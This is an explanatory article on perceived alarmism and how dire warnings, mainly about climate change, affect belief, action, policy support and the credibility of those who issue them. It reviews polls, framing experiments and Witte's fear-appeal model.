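# Perceived Alarmism and the Credibility Costs of Apocalyptic Warnings

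## What perceived alarmism is and how it is measured

Perceived alarmism is an audience's judgement that a speaker overstates a danger, whether or not the speaker does. It matters to anyone who must warn the public about dangers most people cannot check for themselves, such as climate change, hurricanes, epidemics and, in recent years, advanced artificial intelligence. Much of the research concerns climate change, and pollsters have measured perceived alarmism on that subject since 1997.

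The environment chapter of NatCen's *British Social Attitudes 39* (2023) opens with a passage from remarks that António Guterres, the Secretary-General of the United Nations, made on 4 April 2022 about a new report from the UN's panel of climate scientists. "We are on a fast track to climate disaster," he said. Suppose two people hear this on the news. One is frightened. The other decides that Guterres is exaggerating and resolves to take him less seriously next time. They disagree about the speaker, but the second listener may well accept that the planet is warming, and may even worry about it a little.

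Guterres also spoke of an "unliveable world", which is apocalyptic framing because it presents a risk as the possible end of humanity, civilisation or a livable world. Danger and catastrophe already dominated the tone of talk about climate change when the geographer Mike Hulme wrote *The conquering of climate*. Hulme credits the scholars Killingworth and Palmer with first labelling this talk "apocalyptic" in 1996. A fear appeal is a broader category that includes any message describing a threat in order to change what people believe or do, even a non-apocalyptic one such as a leaflet on smoking and lung cancer.

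### Alarming and alarmist claims

An alarming claim may be true, and it is alarmist only if it is stronger than the evidence supports. A doctor who tells a patient that they have a malignant tumour alarms the patient, but would be alarmist only if the scan showed a cyst.

Distinguishing alarming language from alarmist language requires comparing the words with the evidence. In *The new climate discourse* (2008), the climate scientist James Risbey did this for six expressions that were then dividing climatologists, including "catastrophic", "urgent" and "irreversible". He took the ordinary meaning of each and asked whether it was consistent with the science, inconsistent with it, or ambiguous. On balance he judged the expressions consistent, and so alarming rather than alarmist. The test is fairly lenient, because all six expressions are imprecise, as Risbey grants, and a vague word is easier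 to reconcile with the evidence than a number or a date. He also traced part of the dispute among climatologists to a scientific disagreement about how, and how fast, ice sheets break down under sustained warming. When experts disagree like this, one can sincerely call a claim alarmist that another considers accurate.

Audiences do not usually make this comparison, and they can get the answer wrong in either direction. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2012) argue that restraint is a norm among scientists and tends to make many of them "cautious rather than alarmist". If so, a listener who assumes every scientific warning is exaggerated and discounts it will often end up further from the truth. People also use the word as an attack, as Donald Trump did at Davos in the week that Daily Maverick (2020) put Risbey's old question to him again. A poll can therefore show how many people think a danger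 is overstated, but not whether anyone overstated it.

### Source credibility

The second listener's reaction to the speech depends partly on how credible that listener already finds Guterres. Researchers define source credibility as how much an audience thinks a speaker knows the truth (expertise) and will tell it (trustworthiness).

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, ran the classic experiment at Yale. They gave history students short articles on four topics then in dispute and varied the name printed at the end. One topic was whether anyone could yet build a practicable atomic submarine. Some students read an article on it attributed to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom about 94 percent of the class had rated trustworthy, while others read it attributed to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which about 1 percent had rated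 trustworthy.

The students learned the facts about equally well from both kinds of source, with 84.0 and 81.5 percent of quiz answers correct. But across the four topics, a net 23.0 percent of cases shifted towards the article's position when it carried a trusted name, and 6.6 percent when it carried a distrusted one, after subtracting shifts the other way. Hovland and Weiss described the distrustful reader's attitude as "I know what he is saying, but I don't believe it", which also fits the second listener.

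Four weeks later the gap had closed. Agreement with the trusted sources had fallen by 10.7 points, and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen by 7.4. Psychologists call the delayed rise the sleeper effect. Hovland and Weiss suggest that people gradually stop connecting what they read with who wrote it. They expected no such recovery when a communicator and a position are so closely linked that thinking of one brings the other to mind. That would apply to a speaker whom the public knows mainly for a single warning.

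Hovland and Weiss based their main analysis on only 61 students. They also included no neutral source, so we can't tell whether a good reputation makes a message more persuasive or a bad one makes it less so. More importantly, they kept the message the same and varied the speaker, whereas perceived alarmism involves the reverse effect, that of a message on the speaker's reputation. Their experiment gives some idea of what a speaker loses along with credibility, but testing whether a dire warning reduces credibility requires varying the warning.

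Hovland and Weiss had asked their students only how trustworthy each source was. The split into expertise and trustworthiness came in 1953, from Hovland and two other colleagues, and Hanimann, Heimann and colleagues (2023), in *Believing in Credibility Measures*, report that researchers still use it widely. A typical modern questionnaire consists of pairs of opposite adjectives with seven points between them. The version that James McCroskey and Jason Teven published in 1999, which *Source Credibility Measures* reproduces in full, has eighteen pairs in three groups:

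- competence, with pairs such as "inexpert–expert" and "informed–uninformed"
- trustworthiness, with pairs such as "honest–dishonest" and "phony–genuine"
- goodwill, with pairs such as "self-centered–not self-centered"

The instructions forbid adding the three scores together. In *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age*, Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme (2015) identified three similar dimensions (expertise, integrity and benevolence) for judging scientists whom people meet only online. When 237 people rated the author of an invented science blog, their scores for expertise and benevolence correlated at just 0.37, so readers can evidently think an author knows the subject and still doubt the author's intentions.

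Expertise and trustworthiness should be measured separately because a single credibility score would hide which of them a listener doubts when hearing a warning. One listener may doubt Guterres's expertise, thinking that he has misunderstood the science. Another may think that he understands it perfectly but exaggerates it to get governments to act. That is a doubt about his trustworthiness, and a list of his scientific advisers would do little to settle it.

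Hanimann and colleagues reviewed 181 articles from 1951 to 2018 and found no consensus on how to define or measure credibility. They distinguish credibility, which people judge when they encounter a particular message, from trust, an attitude based on earlier experience. They also separate the credibility of a source from that of a message. Under these distinctions, perceived alarmism starts as a judgment of a message ("that is overblown") and becomes harmful when it turns into a judgment of the person ("so he is unreliable"). The first judgment does not have to lead to the second, as when people forgive a friend who exaggerates.

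### Four outcomes

A dire warning could change at least four things, and writers who say that a warning "works" or "backfires" often don't specify which they mean. The first is belief in the risk, which researchers measure by asking people how concerned they are or how likely they think the harm is. The second is willingness to act, for instance to pay more for electricity and use less of it. The third is support for policy. The fourth is trust in the speaker, which researchers usually measure with the adjective scales described above.

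*Narratives of hope and concern* (van Eck and van der Meer, 2025) shows why a message's perceived emotional intensity should be measured separately from its credibility and other effects. In the experiment, 882 Americans read a blog post by a fictional climate scientist, Professor Wilson, who sounded pessimistic, optimistic or neutral about the planet's future. The pessimistic Wilson wrote of being "extremely scared", and readers rated that post as more emotionally intense than the neutral one (4.55 against 3.87 on a seven-point scale). No other difference between the two versions was statistically significant. Wilson's credibility was 5.01 with the pessimistic text and 4.86 with the neutral one, concern about climate change was 4.86 and 4.76, and willingness to act was 4.10 and 4.11.

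Conclusions about the pessimistic blog post depend on which outcome is measured. It affected readers' emotions, but it neither made them more willing to act nor harmed the scientist's reputation. The result is limited as evidence on alarmism because a professor expressing fear is much milder than an apocalyptic warning, and van Eck and van der Meer did not measure support for policy or ask whether Wilson was exaggerating.

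Surveys also show that these outcomes are only loosely related. In Britain in 2021, NatCen found that 76 percent of people who were very concerned about the environment would pay in some way to protect it, while 10 percent would not. In the United States, support for climate policy can be more common than the belief that climate change is harming people. A Pew poll of March 2026, reported in Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026), found that only a fifth of Republicans and people leaning Republican held that belief, yet 31 percent of Republicans supported more federal climate policy. Some of these supporters presumably have other reasons, such as cleaner air.

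Each outcome has its own causes, so a change in one does not establish a change in another. Willingness to act depends on money and on whether the action seems worth taking. Support for a policy depends on who proposes it and who pays. In *What is climate change scepticism*, Capstick and Pidgeon (2013) used discussion groups and a survey of the British public to distinguish doubts about whether climate change is real from doubts about whether anything people do about it will help. The second kind was more closely associated with a lack of concern. A warning that convinced people with this second kind of doubt of the science might not make them any more likely to act.

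In the surveys, concerned people are more willing to pay than unconcerned people, but this compares different people at one moment. It doesn't show that a speech that made unconcerned people more concerned would also make them more willing to pay. Similarly, the second listener's lower opinion of Guterres might do the climate no harm if that listener already believed in the risk and voted accordingly.

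### The Gallup series

The longest-running measure of perceived alarmism is a question that the polling company Gallup first put to Americans in 1997. Interviewers ask people to think about what is said in the news, and then whether the seriousness of global warming is generally exaggerated, generally correct or generally underestimated. Gallup (2011) prints the exact wording. These are some of the readings:

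| Year | Percent answering "generally exaggerated" |
|---|---|
| 1997 | 31 |
| 2004 | 38 |
| 2006 | 30 |
| 2009 | 41 |
| 2010 | 48 |
| 2011 | 43 |
| 2025 | 41 |
| 2026 | 32 |

Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* reports the most recent figures, from a poll of 2–18 March 2026. When asked about news coverage of global warming, 32 percent of Americans said its seriousness was "exaggerated", the lowest share since 2006, and 44 percent said it was "underestimated", the highest share Gallup has recorded. Among Republicans, 71 percent answered "exaggerated", compared with 3 percent of Democrats.

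The climb to 48 percent may not mean that the public was growing tired of apocalyptic warnings. Gallup's *Americans' Global Warming Concerns Continue to Drop* (2010) shows that several other beliefs fell at the same time. The share of Americans who said most scientists believe global warming is occurring dropped 13 points in two years, and the share who expected a serious threat in their own lifetimes fell from 40 to 32 percent. Someone who stops believing in a danger will naturally start to find the news about it exaggerated, even if the reporting hasn't changed. Gallup suggested several possible causes other than exaggerated warnings, including allegations that scientists had doctored the temperature record, a snowy winter and the growing partisanship of the issue.

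The fall between 2025 and 2026 looks different. The share answering "exaggerated" dropped nine points, but the share expecting a threat to their own way of life did not rise, going from 48 to 45 percent. Gallup tentatively suggests that the problem may have looked neglected because the Trump administration had cast doubt on climate change and was undoing earlier policies. If so, perceived alarmism can fall substantially even when the people issuing warnings do nothing differently.

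The question is also weak for this purpose because it concerns the news and not any particular speaker. A person can answer "exaggerated" because they dislike journalists, even if they trust climate scientists completely. *Scepticism and uncertainty about climate change* (Whitmarsh, 2011) found that the share of British respondents who thought claims about the issue were exaggerated doubled between 2003 and 2008, though outright denial was less common. Physics World gives the figures as 15 and 29 percent, and adds that over half of the people in the later survey thought the media too "alarmist". Whether most of that sample appeared to perceive exaggeration therefore depended on whether they were asked about the claims or about the media.

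Some researchers also include questions about alarmism in general scales of scepticism. Capstick and Pidgeon point out that Whitmarsh's twelve-item scale combined doubts about warming itself with items on alarmist reporting and on whether people make too much fuss. A higher score on such a scale could mean more disbelief, more irritation with the coverage, or both. Researchers could measure perceived alarmism more cleanly by showing people a named speaker's statement and asking whether it overstated the danger, with a separate question about belief in the danger.

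Perceived alarmism may keep fewer people from worrying than the Gallup series suggests. Climate Outreach, a British charity, asked the 77 percent of Britons who were not "very worried" about climate change what stopped them from worrying more. Fourteen percent of this group, or roughly one Briton in nine, said that the risks are exaggerated. More than twice as many, 34 percent, said that they had more immediate concerns, though people are imperfect judges of their own reasons.

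## Experiments with dire climate messages

Surveys can measure how many people find climate warnings exaggerated, but testing how a warning affects people requires an experiment. Researchers randomly assign people different versions of a message and compare their answers. So far this work has not settled whether dire messages help. Troy et al. (2025), in *Can you picture it*, describe a debate between scholars who fear that frightening messages make climate change look insurmountable and others who fear that people grow complacent without a sense of threat. Rode and Ditto (2021) mention another view, that targeting any emotion is a poor strategy because people's feelings about the climate vary so much.

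### Belief in a just world

Much of the case that dire messages backfire goes back to *Apocalypse Soon?* by Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer (2011). Their explanation starts from belief in a just world, the conviction that life is broadly fair and people get what they deserve. Climate change conflicts with this conviction because many of the people it will hurt, such as young children, did nothing to cause it. Someone who strongly believes in a just world and hears about their suffering can either accept that the world is less fair than they thought or decide that the danger isn't real. Feinberg and Willer proposed that many people deny or discount the danger, and then become less willing to act on it.

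The Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows* describes research that began with an experiment on 97 Berkeley undergraduates. Researchers measured each student's political attitudes, scepticism about global warming and belief that the world is just. The students then read an article about global warming that ended with either catastrophic consequences or possible solutions. Among those who believed strongly in a just world, the catastrophic ending increased scepticism and the hopeful ending reduced it. Students with a weak belief in a just world did not show this pattern.

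People who think the world is fair may also differ from others in ways that could explain this result. Feinberg and Willer therefore ran an online experiment to try to change the belief itself. According to Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*, they asked 45 people in 15 American cities to unscramble sentences. Half received sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", and the others received sentences such as "Often, justice will not prevail". This technique is called priming, and in theory it makes an idea briefly more influential. The participants also watched a dire video in which global warming threatened children. Those who had unscrambled the sentences about justice prevailing were more sceptical afterwards, and less willing to cut their own emissions.

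If Feinberg and Willer are right, some people may judge a warning alarmist to protect themselves. The listener who decided that Guterres was exaggerating may have found the speech hard to bear, and better evidence would not make it much easier to bear. This interpretation goes beyond the data, however, because Feinberg and Willer measured doubts about global warming, not doubts about the speaker. A listener can protect a belief in a just world by doubting the speaker while still accepting that the planet is warming.

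The experiments are also weaker evidence about dire messages in general than they are reputed to be. Both versions of the article that students read were dire, and they differed in whether they offered a solution, so the experiment did not compare a dire message with a calm one. Everyone in the online experiment saw the same video, so that experiment compared people in two states of mind rather than two messages.

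The more serious problem is the small number of participants. With 45 people in two groups, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 0.6 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much answers typically vary from person to person). The student experiment needed even more participants, because it tested whether the ending mattered more to one kind of student than to another. With 97 students split into four equal groups, the margin of error on that comparison is about 0.8 standard deviations. Both figures are rough. Samples this small can easily miss a real effect, and they tend to exaggerate the effects they detect, because only a large difference counts as statistically significant. If the true effect in the online experiment were 0.15 standard deviations, the measured effect would have to be about four times that size to reach significance.

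Feinberg and Willer have raised this problem themselves. In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*, Willer, Abeles and colleagues (2021), including Feinberg, called the original studies underpowered and noted that public opinion had since shifted. They proposed new versions with 6,860 participants in total, about 48 times the 142 in the 2011 studies. The proposal doesn't show that the original findings were wrong, but it is a good reason not to rely heavily on them.

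There is also some reason to doubt the priming. Another team had reported that priming people with ideas about temperature changed their concern about global warming. FORRT's *How warm days increase belief in global warming*, an entry in an atlas of replications, reports that the Many Labs 2 project repeated the test in 2018 and found an effect of −0.03 standard deviations, practically zero, compared with 0.31 in the original. Primes about justice might still work, but this failure makes it riskier to rely on an effect shown once, in 45 people.

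### Sharing, policy support and tree planting

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested a dire message on a far larger scale in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*. Their megastudy, a single experiment that compares many messages at once, tested eleven approaches chosen from behavioural scientists' suggestions. The team randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of these approaches or to a control group, which read a passage from a literary text.

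One of the eleven was a "doom and gloom" message designed to provoke negative emotions. An excerpt reprinted by Resilience warns readers who worry mainly about polar bears, glaciers and rising seas that "you are barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible". The message is much closer to apocalyptic framing than the fictional Professor Wilson's frightened blog post.

Afterwards the participants answered questions about their belief in climate change and policies such as carbon taxes. They also said whether they would share on social media a fact about how much eating less meat and dairy could cut emissions. Finally, they could work through up to eight pages of a tedious task, picking out numbers with an even first digit and an odd second digit. For every page they finished, the researchers paid to plant a tree.

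The doom message increased willingness to share by 12.1 percentage points (uncertainty range 9.8 to 14.6), more than any other approach. Effects on the other outcomes were much smaller. Making climate change feel closer to home raised belief the most, by 2.3 points out of 100. Writing a letter for a child to read in the future raised policy support the most, by 2.6 points. No approach increased tree planting, and four, including the doom message, appeared to reduce it.

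These figures help in judging the 2011 experiments. A change of 2.3 points would equal 0.6 standard deviations only if the standard deviation were under four points, and people's beliefs about climate change vary far more than that. If the strongest of eleven approaches has such a small effect on belief, an experiment on 45 people is unlikely to measure such effects reliably.

Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that the doom message may have reduced tree planting by leaving people too discouraged to see much point in it. Fatigue is another possible explanation. The approaches that reduced planting were the ones that took longest to complete, and the tree task came last, when some participants were presumably tired. After the researchers adjusted for time, five other approaches increased planting, though some of the reductions remained. About half of all participants finished all eight pages,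 which left limited room for any message to raise the total.

Results also depended on what people already believed. The average participant scored 85.7 out of 100 for belief in climate change, so Vlasceanu and colleagues estimated separate effects for people at lower levels. Among those below about 65 points, the doom message appeared to reduce support for climate policy. Yet even people who generally did not believe in climate change became more willing to share the fact about food. Campaigners who judge a dire message by how often it is shared could therefore think they were winning over sceptics while losing their support for policy.

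This drop in policy support is the megastudy's closest result to the backfire that Feinberg and Willer reported, but they found that dire messages made some people doubt global warming itself. Vlasceanu and colleagues found no clear change in belief from the doom message, whatever people believed at the start. They did not sort participants by belief in a just world, so they could have missed a backfire confined to people with that belief. They also had to infer starting beliefs statistically, which makes the results for sceptics less reliable than the overall averages.

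The megastudy also gives a reason to be careful with expert advice about doom messages. In a linked experiment, academics and members of the public tried to predict how each approach would perform in the United States. The academics were more accurate than the public on belief and policy support, but neither group predicted the effects on tree planting more accurately than simple rules such as "nothing will have an effect".

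### Good news and motivation

One response to these results would be to replace gloomy messages with hopeful ones. Hornsey and Fielding (2016), in *A cautionary note about messages of hope*, tested this with the real news that 2014 was the first year in 40 in which global carbon emissions had not grown. They first surveyed 574 people and found that motivation to reduce emissions was strongly correlated with negative emotions and much more weakly with hope. People with stronger negative emotions also tended to feel more able to make a difference.

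Hornsey and Fielding gave 431 people an optimistic, a pessimistic or a neutral message about progress in reducing emissions. Compared with the pessimistic message, the optimistic one made people feel less at risk and less distressed, and as a result they were less motivated to help. It did not make them feel more capable, which was supposed to be the advantage of hope.

The experiment compared people who read an optimistic message with people who read a pessimistic one, so part of the gap may come from bad news increasing motivation rather than good news reducing it. The pessimistic message also described only slow progress, which is much milder than a warning that civilisation will end. Still, the experiment points to a drawback of optimistic messages that critics of apocalyptic warnings can overlook. People who hear that a problem is getting better may reasonably conclude that it needs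 less of their help.

Positive messages have done better in more recent work. Goldwert and colleagues (2026), including Feinberg and Willer, tested 17 approaches on 31,324 Americans in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* and measured public, political and financial advocacy. The Stanford Daily reported the main result under the headline *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026). In one exercise, participants wrote about patriotic reasons for protecting the environment.

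Both findings can be true, because messages can be positive about different things. Hornsey and Fielding gave people good news about emissions, which is a reason to relax. An essay on patriotism and nature gives people a reason to help without implying that the danger is passing. A good result for positive messages also does not show that dire ones fail, since an audience could respond to both.

### Crisis and opportunity headlines

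More people see headlines than read a full page of dire climate news. For *Affective framing of environmental news headlines influences engagement, donations, and memory*, Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025) rewrote real environmental headlines to emphasise either crisis or opportunity. In an example printed in the Center for Media at Risk's *How Climate News Framing Impacts Readers* (2026), the crisis version is headed "Climate change threatens to destroy Alaska village" and describes homes close to falling into the ocean. In the opportunity version, the villagers "adapt to climate change threats" and life in the community goes on.

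Neither version is necessarily alarmist. A village can be close to destruction while its residents adapt, so a journalist who puts the threat in the headline has not overstated anything. The study therefore tests the effect of emphasis, since an honest communicator usually has to choose what to emphasize.

In two experiments, both the crisis and opportunity versions made people more eager to read and share the story than the original headline did. The crisis versions had the strongest immediate effects, increasing sharing and donations of real money to charity. But they impaired memory for a story's peripheral details, while the opportunity versions improved memory for its content. Sinclair and colleagues also classified more than 25,000 climate headlines on social media and found that both kinds of framing were associated with more likes, reposts and replies. The social media data are weaker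 evidence about causes because outlets may reserve dramatic headlines for dramatic events.

If dire messages generally made people feel that action was pointless, they should have reduced donations as well as tree planting, but they didn't. Donating takes seconds, whereas the tree-planting task took a good deal of patience. The two results are therefore consistent with the idea that a dire message encourages quick actions and does little for slow ones. They may also differ simply because people can help a village more easily than a planet.

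The Center for Media at Risk advises journalists to use crisis framing for immediate results and opportunity framing to inform the public and support sustained action. The advice on informing people follows from the memory results, but the advice on sustained action is more speculative, since remembering an article better does not mean acting on it for years.

### "Emergency" and news credibility

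A message could do well on all these measures and still damage its sender's reputation. *Upping the ante?* (Feldman and Hart, 2021) tested one form of this concern by showing people invented Twitter news posts that used the words "climate change", "climate crisis" or "climate emergency". The posts covered impacts such as wildfires, actions such as youth protests and state climate plans, or both. The study had 2,333 participants, according to New Statesman (2021).

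The choice of term did not affect people's fear, hope, support for policy, intention to take political action, or belief that people can deal with the problem together. But "climate emergency" made the posts seem less credible and less newsworthy than "climate change" did. Feldman and Hart describe these effects as small, in a passage quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Word of the Week*, and they report no such loss for "climate crisis".

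Grist, which interviewed Feldman, suggests that "emergency" may have lost news organisations some trust because it sounded alarmist. That is plausible, and would make this a rare direct example of perceived alarmism harming credibility. But credibility could have dropped for other reasons, such as readers associating the phrase with activists rather than reporters. The result is also about the news posts, and readers may think less of a post without thinking less of its publisher.

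The subject of the posts had a more consistent effect than the term they used. Axios' *What moves the climate communications needle* (2021) reports that posts about impacts produced more fear, less hope and less confidence in people's ability to act than posts about action. Grist adds that people found stories about solutions more credible and resisted them less. Gloom may not explain all of this difference, because a sceptic may dispute what a post about wildfires claims climate change is doing, while hardly anyone disputes that a state has published a plan.

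The experiment was also a mild test, since participants saw only a few words in a few short posts. Grist notes that longer exposure might have more effect. Feldman also wondered whether people still noticed the terms. According to a report cited by Grist, "climate crisis" was 20 times more common in 2021 than in 2018, and "climate emergency" 76 times more common. Feldman and Hart did not measure long-term effects. Axios notes that years of hearing about an emergency could build support for action or lead some people to stop paying attention.

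Earlier experiments had found stronger effects. Grist describes a 2013 experiment in which college students who read about the "climate crisis" were the least concerned, while those who read about "climate disruption" were the most concerned. NAAEE's *Investigating the Best Term for Global Warming*, a summary by an association of environmental educators, describes an exploratory study of similar terms in which "climate crisis" was the most likely to cause a backlash of disbelief. In Taiwan in 2020, the term backfired among people with a conservative outlook. Feldman and Hart also looked at political ideology but did not find this effect.

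### Familiar and unfamiliar terms

In 2019 *The Guardian* announced that it would start using stronger terms because its editor, Katharine Viner, thought "climate change" sounded "rather passive and gentle". The USC Price School's *Just say “climate change”* describes how Wändi Bruine de Bruin and colleagues tested this intuition on 5,137 Americans. The researchers assigned each person one of five terms and asked how familiar, concerning and urgent it was. They also asked about support for climate policies and willingness to eat less red meat.

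*If You Want Americans to Pay Attention to Climate Change* (The Conversation, 2024) reports that "climate change" and "global warming" were the most familiar and most concerning terms. "Climate justice", which only 33 percent of people recognised, ranked lowest, and "climate crisis" and "climate emergency" fell in between. The researchers found no evidence that the alternative terms increased urgency or willingness to act.

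The order of the terms suggests that alarm wasn't what put people off. If it had been, "emergency" should have done worst, but "justice", which is not alarming at all, did worst. Bruine de Bruin's simpler explanation is that it's harder to feel concern about something you're not sure you've heard of. The result is sometimes taken as proof that people dislike alarming language, and the university's article says that "the gentler approach is more effective". But support for policy and willingness to eat less meat were roughly the same whichever term people saw.

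Concern varied far more by party than by wording. Concern about "climate change" was 91 percent among Democrats, 74 percent among independents and 37 percent among Republicans. No change of wording in the study came close to closing the 54-point gap between Democrats and Republicans.

*Calling it the 'climate crisis' doesn't spur more action* (Young, 2025) describes two further experiments, published by Danielle Goldwert and colleagues in 2024. In the larger one, 6,132 people from 63 countries read a definition of climate change under one of eight names. About three quarters were willing to take action, whatever the name. The other experiment, with 1,601 American adults, added "global boiling", a phrase Guterres made famous in 2023. Even this phrase did not affect concern, willingness to act or support for policy.

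These results are somewhat reassuring for advocates, since using the word "emergency" seems to do little harm, at least when someone uses it once. But the results also weaken the main argument for using stronger words, which was that people would take the problem more seriously. They provide little evidence about the effects of a speech or book that argues at length that civilisation may end, because such a message changes the claims made about climate change as well as the name for it.

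### Felt pressure and perceived manipulation

A dire message might also cause distrust because people dislike being pushed. Psychologists call this reactance, which Jack Brehm described in 1966 as resistance to pressure that people feel on their freedom to choose or think for themselves. A warning can create such pressure without containing an order. "We have five years to save the planet" leaves little freedom for someone who wants to think it over, and one way to regain that freedom is to decide that the speaker is exaggerating.

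The megastudy by Vlasceanu and colleagues tested an appeal to work together, the kind that invites people to "join in" with what others are doing. The appeal was not dire, but it seems well suited to provoking reactance. Earlier research had found that such appeals could increase charitable giving. Among people with very little belief in climate change, however, this one reduced willingness to share climate information by up to 12 percent. It also slightly reduced policy support among people with moderate belief.

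Reactance is a plausible explanation, since an invitation to join in presumes that you agree with the cause, but people who reject a cause may also simply lose interest when they learn that it is popular. The experiment did not measure felt pressure, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. It does suggest that a message can provoke resistance without being frightening. The doom message had the opposite effect on sharing among sceptics, which is evidence against the view that dire language always triggers reactance. Such language might trigger it mainly when the audience can see what the speaker wants from them. That would explain why the doom message reduced sceptics' support for carbon taxes and similar measures but not their willingness to pass on a fact about food.

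Perceived manipulation is a different reaction, in which the audience concludes that a speaker chose words for their effect rather than their accuracy. A person can conclude this without feeling pressured, as when a shopper smiles at an advertisement and ignores it. Perceived manipulation damages the speaker's trustworthiness more than their perceived expertise.

Feldman and Hart's experiment changed only one phrase, so something about "climate emergency" must have made it less credible. Some readers may have taken it as a sign that the newsroom wanted to manipulate them. Alternatively, Bruine de Bruin's results suggest that the phrase may have worked less well because it was unfamiliar. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by asking readers whether they thought the writer was trying to manipulate them.

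Researchers are now testing 20 messages meant to increase Americans' trust in climate scientists. One message in the megastudy's *Questionnaire* is a statement by Douglas Maraun, who studies extreme weather at the University of Graz. He explains that his goal "is not to push for a certain message of global warming", and admits that climate models underestimated how fast European summers have warmed. Another message addresses the suspicion that climate scientists are paid to support particular policies by pointing out that those who work on the US National Climate Assessment volunteer their time. The researchers also ask participants how strongly they like to make up their own minds, which could show whether independent-minded people react differently.

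The study's *Preregistration*, a plan that researchers publish in advance, describes mixed results from earlier attempts. In one experiment, people credited scientists with more expertise when they presented both sides of an argument. In another, messages tailored to American conservatives did not change their trust in scientists. Dire warnings often leave out reassuring information, and the first experiment suggests that a speaker who does this to sound more convincing may seem less expert.

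The megastudy is about raising trust, so it will not directly show how much a dire message reduces it. Van Eck and van der Meer tested this in a 2025 experiment and found the frightened Professor Wilson about as credible as the neutral one. Together with Feldman and Hart's small effect, this suggests that a single dire message does little harm to credibility. Neither experiment covers the harder case of a speaker who has issued apocalyptic warnings for years.

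### Results by outcome

The table shows the direction of each effect. For the experiments on wording, the comparison is with "climate change".

| Study | Sample | Outcome | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feinberg and Willer | 97 students | Belief in warming among strong just-world believers | Down after a catastrophic ending |
| Vlasceanu and colleagues | 59,440 people in 63 countries | Willingness to share | Up 12.1 points after a doom message |
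| Vlasceanu and colleagues | Same | Tree planting | Down, perhaps partly because of time |
| Vlasceanu and colleagues | Those with low to moderate belief | Policy support | Down |
| Hornsey and Fielding | 431 people | Motivation to reduce emissions | Higher after pessimism than after optimism |
| Sinclair and colleagues | Two headline experiments | Sharing and donations | Up with crisis framing |
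| Feldman and Hart | 2,333 people | News credibility | Slightly down with "emergency" |
| Bruine de Bruin and colleagues | 5,137 Americans | Concern | Lower with "crisis" and "emergency" |
| Van Eck and van der Meer | 882 Americans | Trust in a scientist | No significant difference |

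## Fear appeals that offer no way to act

Vlasceanu and colleagues suggested that their doom message may have left people too discouraged to work through a dull task for the sake of a few trees. Health researchers theorize that whether a frightening message discourages people depends less on how frightening it is than on whether they see a way to reduce the danger. Efficacy information is the part of a message that says what would reduce the threat and that the audience can do it.

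### Controlling the danger or the fear

Kim Witte, a communication researcher, introduced the theory, the extended parallel process model, in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992). Earlier theories could explain why stronger fear appeals often persuaded more people, but not why some backfired. Witte proposed that frightened people may try to control either the danger or their own fear, a distinction she took from the psychologist Howard Leventhal.

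In the model, a person who hears a warning first judges two aspects of the threat, susceptibility (how likely the harm is to reach them) and severity (how bad it would be). If the threat seems trivial or irrelevant, they give the message no more thought. Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, gives the example of radon, a radioactive gas that can build up in houses and cause lung cancer. In 1988 two US government bodies advised 80 million households to test for it. The tests were simple and cheap, but few people responded, because they tended to assume their own homes had less radon than average.

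A person who does feel threatened then judges efficacy, which also has two parts: response efficacy (whether the recommended action works) and self-efficacy (whether they can carry it out). Suppose the warning is about skin cancer. Someone who trusts sunscreen and expects to remember it will control the danger by wearing it. Someone who thinks the damage is already done doesn't expect sunscreen to help, so they control their fear instead. They may refuse to think about skin cancer, play down the message, or decide that whoever wrote it is trying to manipulate them. If the message contains no efficacy information, people judge efficacy from their past experience and existing beliefs.

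Perceived threat determines how strongly people respond, and perceived efficacy determines what kind of response they have. Witte calls the point where threat begins to outweigh efficacy the critical point. People with moderate confidence in a remedy become more willing to use it as the warnings grow more frightening, until the danger seems too big for the remedy and they give up. People with great confidence in the remedy never reach that point. If this is right, apocalyptic framing is riskier than milder alarm, because few remedies seem capable of preventing the end of civilisation.

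Witte's model, like Feinberg and Willer's account, suggests that some people call a warning exaggerated to protect themselves, but from a feeling of helplessness rather than a threat to their belief in a just world. The solutions in Feinberg and Willer's hopeful ending could also have worked by raising efficacy. The idea that fear can turn people against a speaker is older than Witte's model. In 1953, Janis and Feshbach listed aggression towards the communicator as a reaction to frightening messages, according to *Appeal to fear in health care*.

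### Two audiences for one warning

Witte also proposed a formula, the discriminating value, for predicting which way an audience will go:

discriminating value = standardised efficacy − standardised threat

To standardise a score, you subtract the average score of everyone surveyed and divide by the standard deviation. This puts threat and efficacy on the same scale, so the threat score can be subtracted from the efficacy score. A positive result predicts that people will control the danger, and a negative one that they will control their fear.

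Suppose officials warn a town that its wells may contain a dangerous chemical. Everyone answers four questions about the threat and four about efficacy, each on a scale from 1 to 7. The average total across the town is 20 for threat, with a standard deviation of 4, and 15 for efficacy, with a standard deviation of 5. In one neighbourhood, most homes have a filter that removes the chemical. In another, people have heard that filters don't work and can't afford them. Using totals from Witte's example, a typical resident of the first neighbourhood scores 22 for threat and 23 for efficacy, while a typical resident of the second scores 22 and 7.

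| | Resident with a filter | Resident without one |
|---|---|---|
| Threat total | 22 | 22 |
| Standardised threat | (22 − 20) ÷ 4 = 0.5 | (22 − 20) ÷ 4 = 0.5 |
| Efficacy total | 23 | 7 |
| Standardised efficacy | (23 − 15) ÷ 5 = 1.6 | (7 − 15) ÷ 5 = −1.6 |
| Discriminating value | 1.1 | −2.1 |

The two residents find the warning equally threatening, but the formula predicts that one will use the filter and the other will avoid the subject or turn against the officials. Witte would have the officials write two messages. People with filters should keep hearing about both the chemical and the remedy. The message for people without filters should leave out the threat, which already frightens them enough, and concentrate on showing that filters work and making them easy to get.

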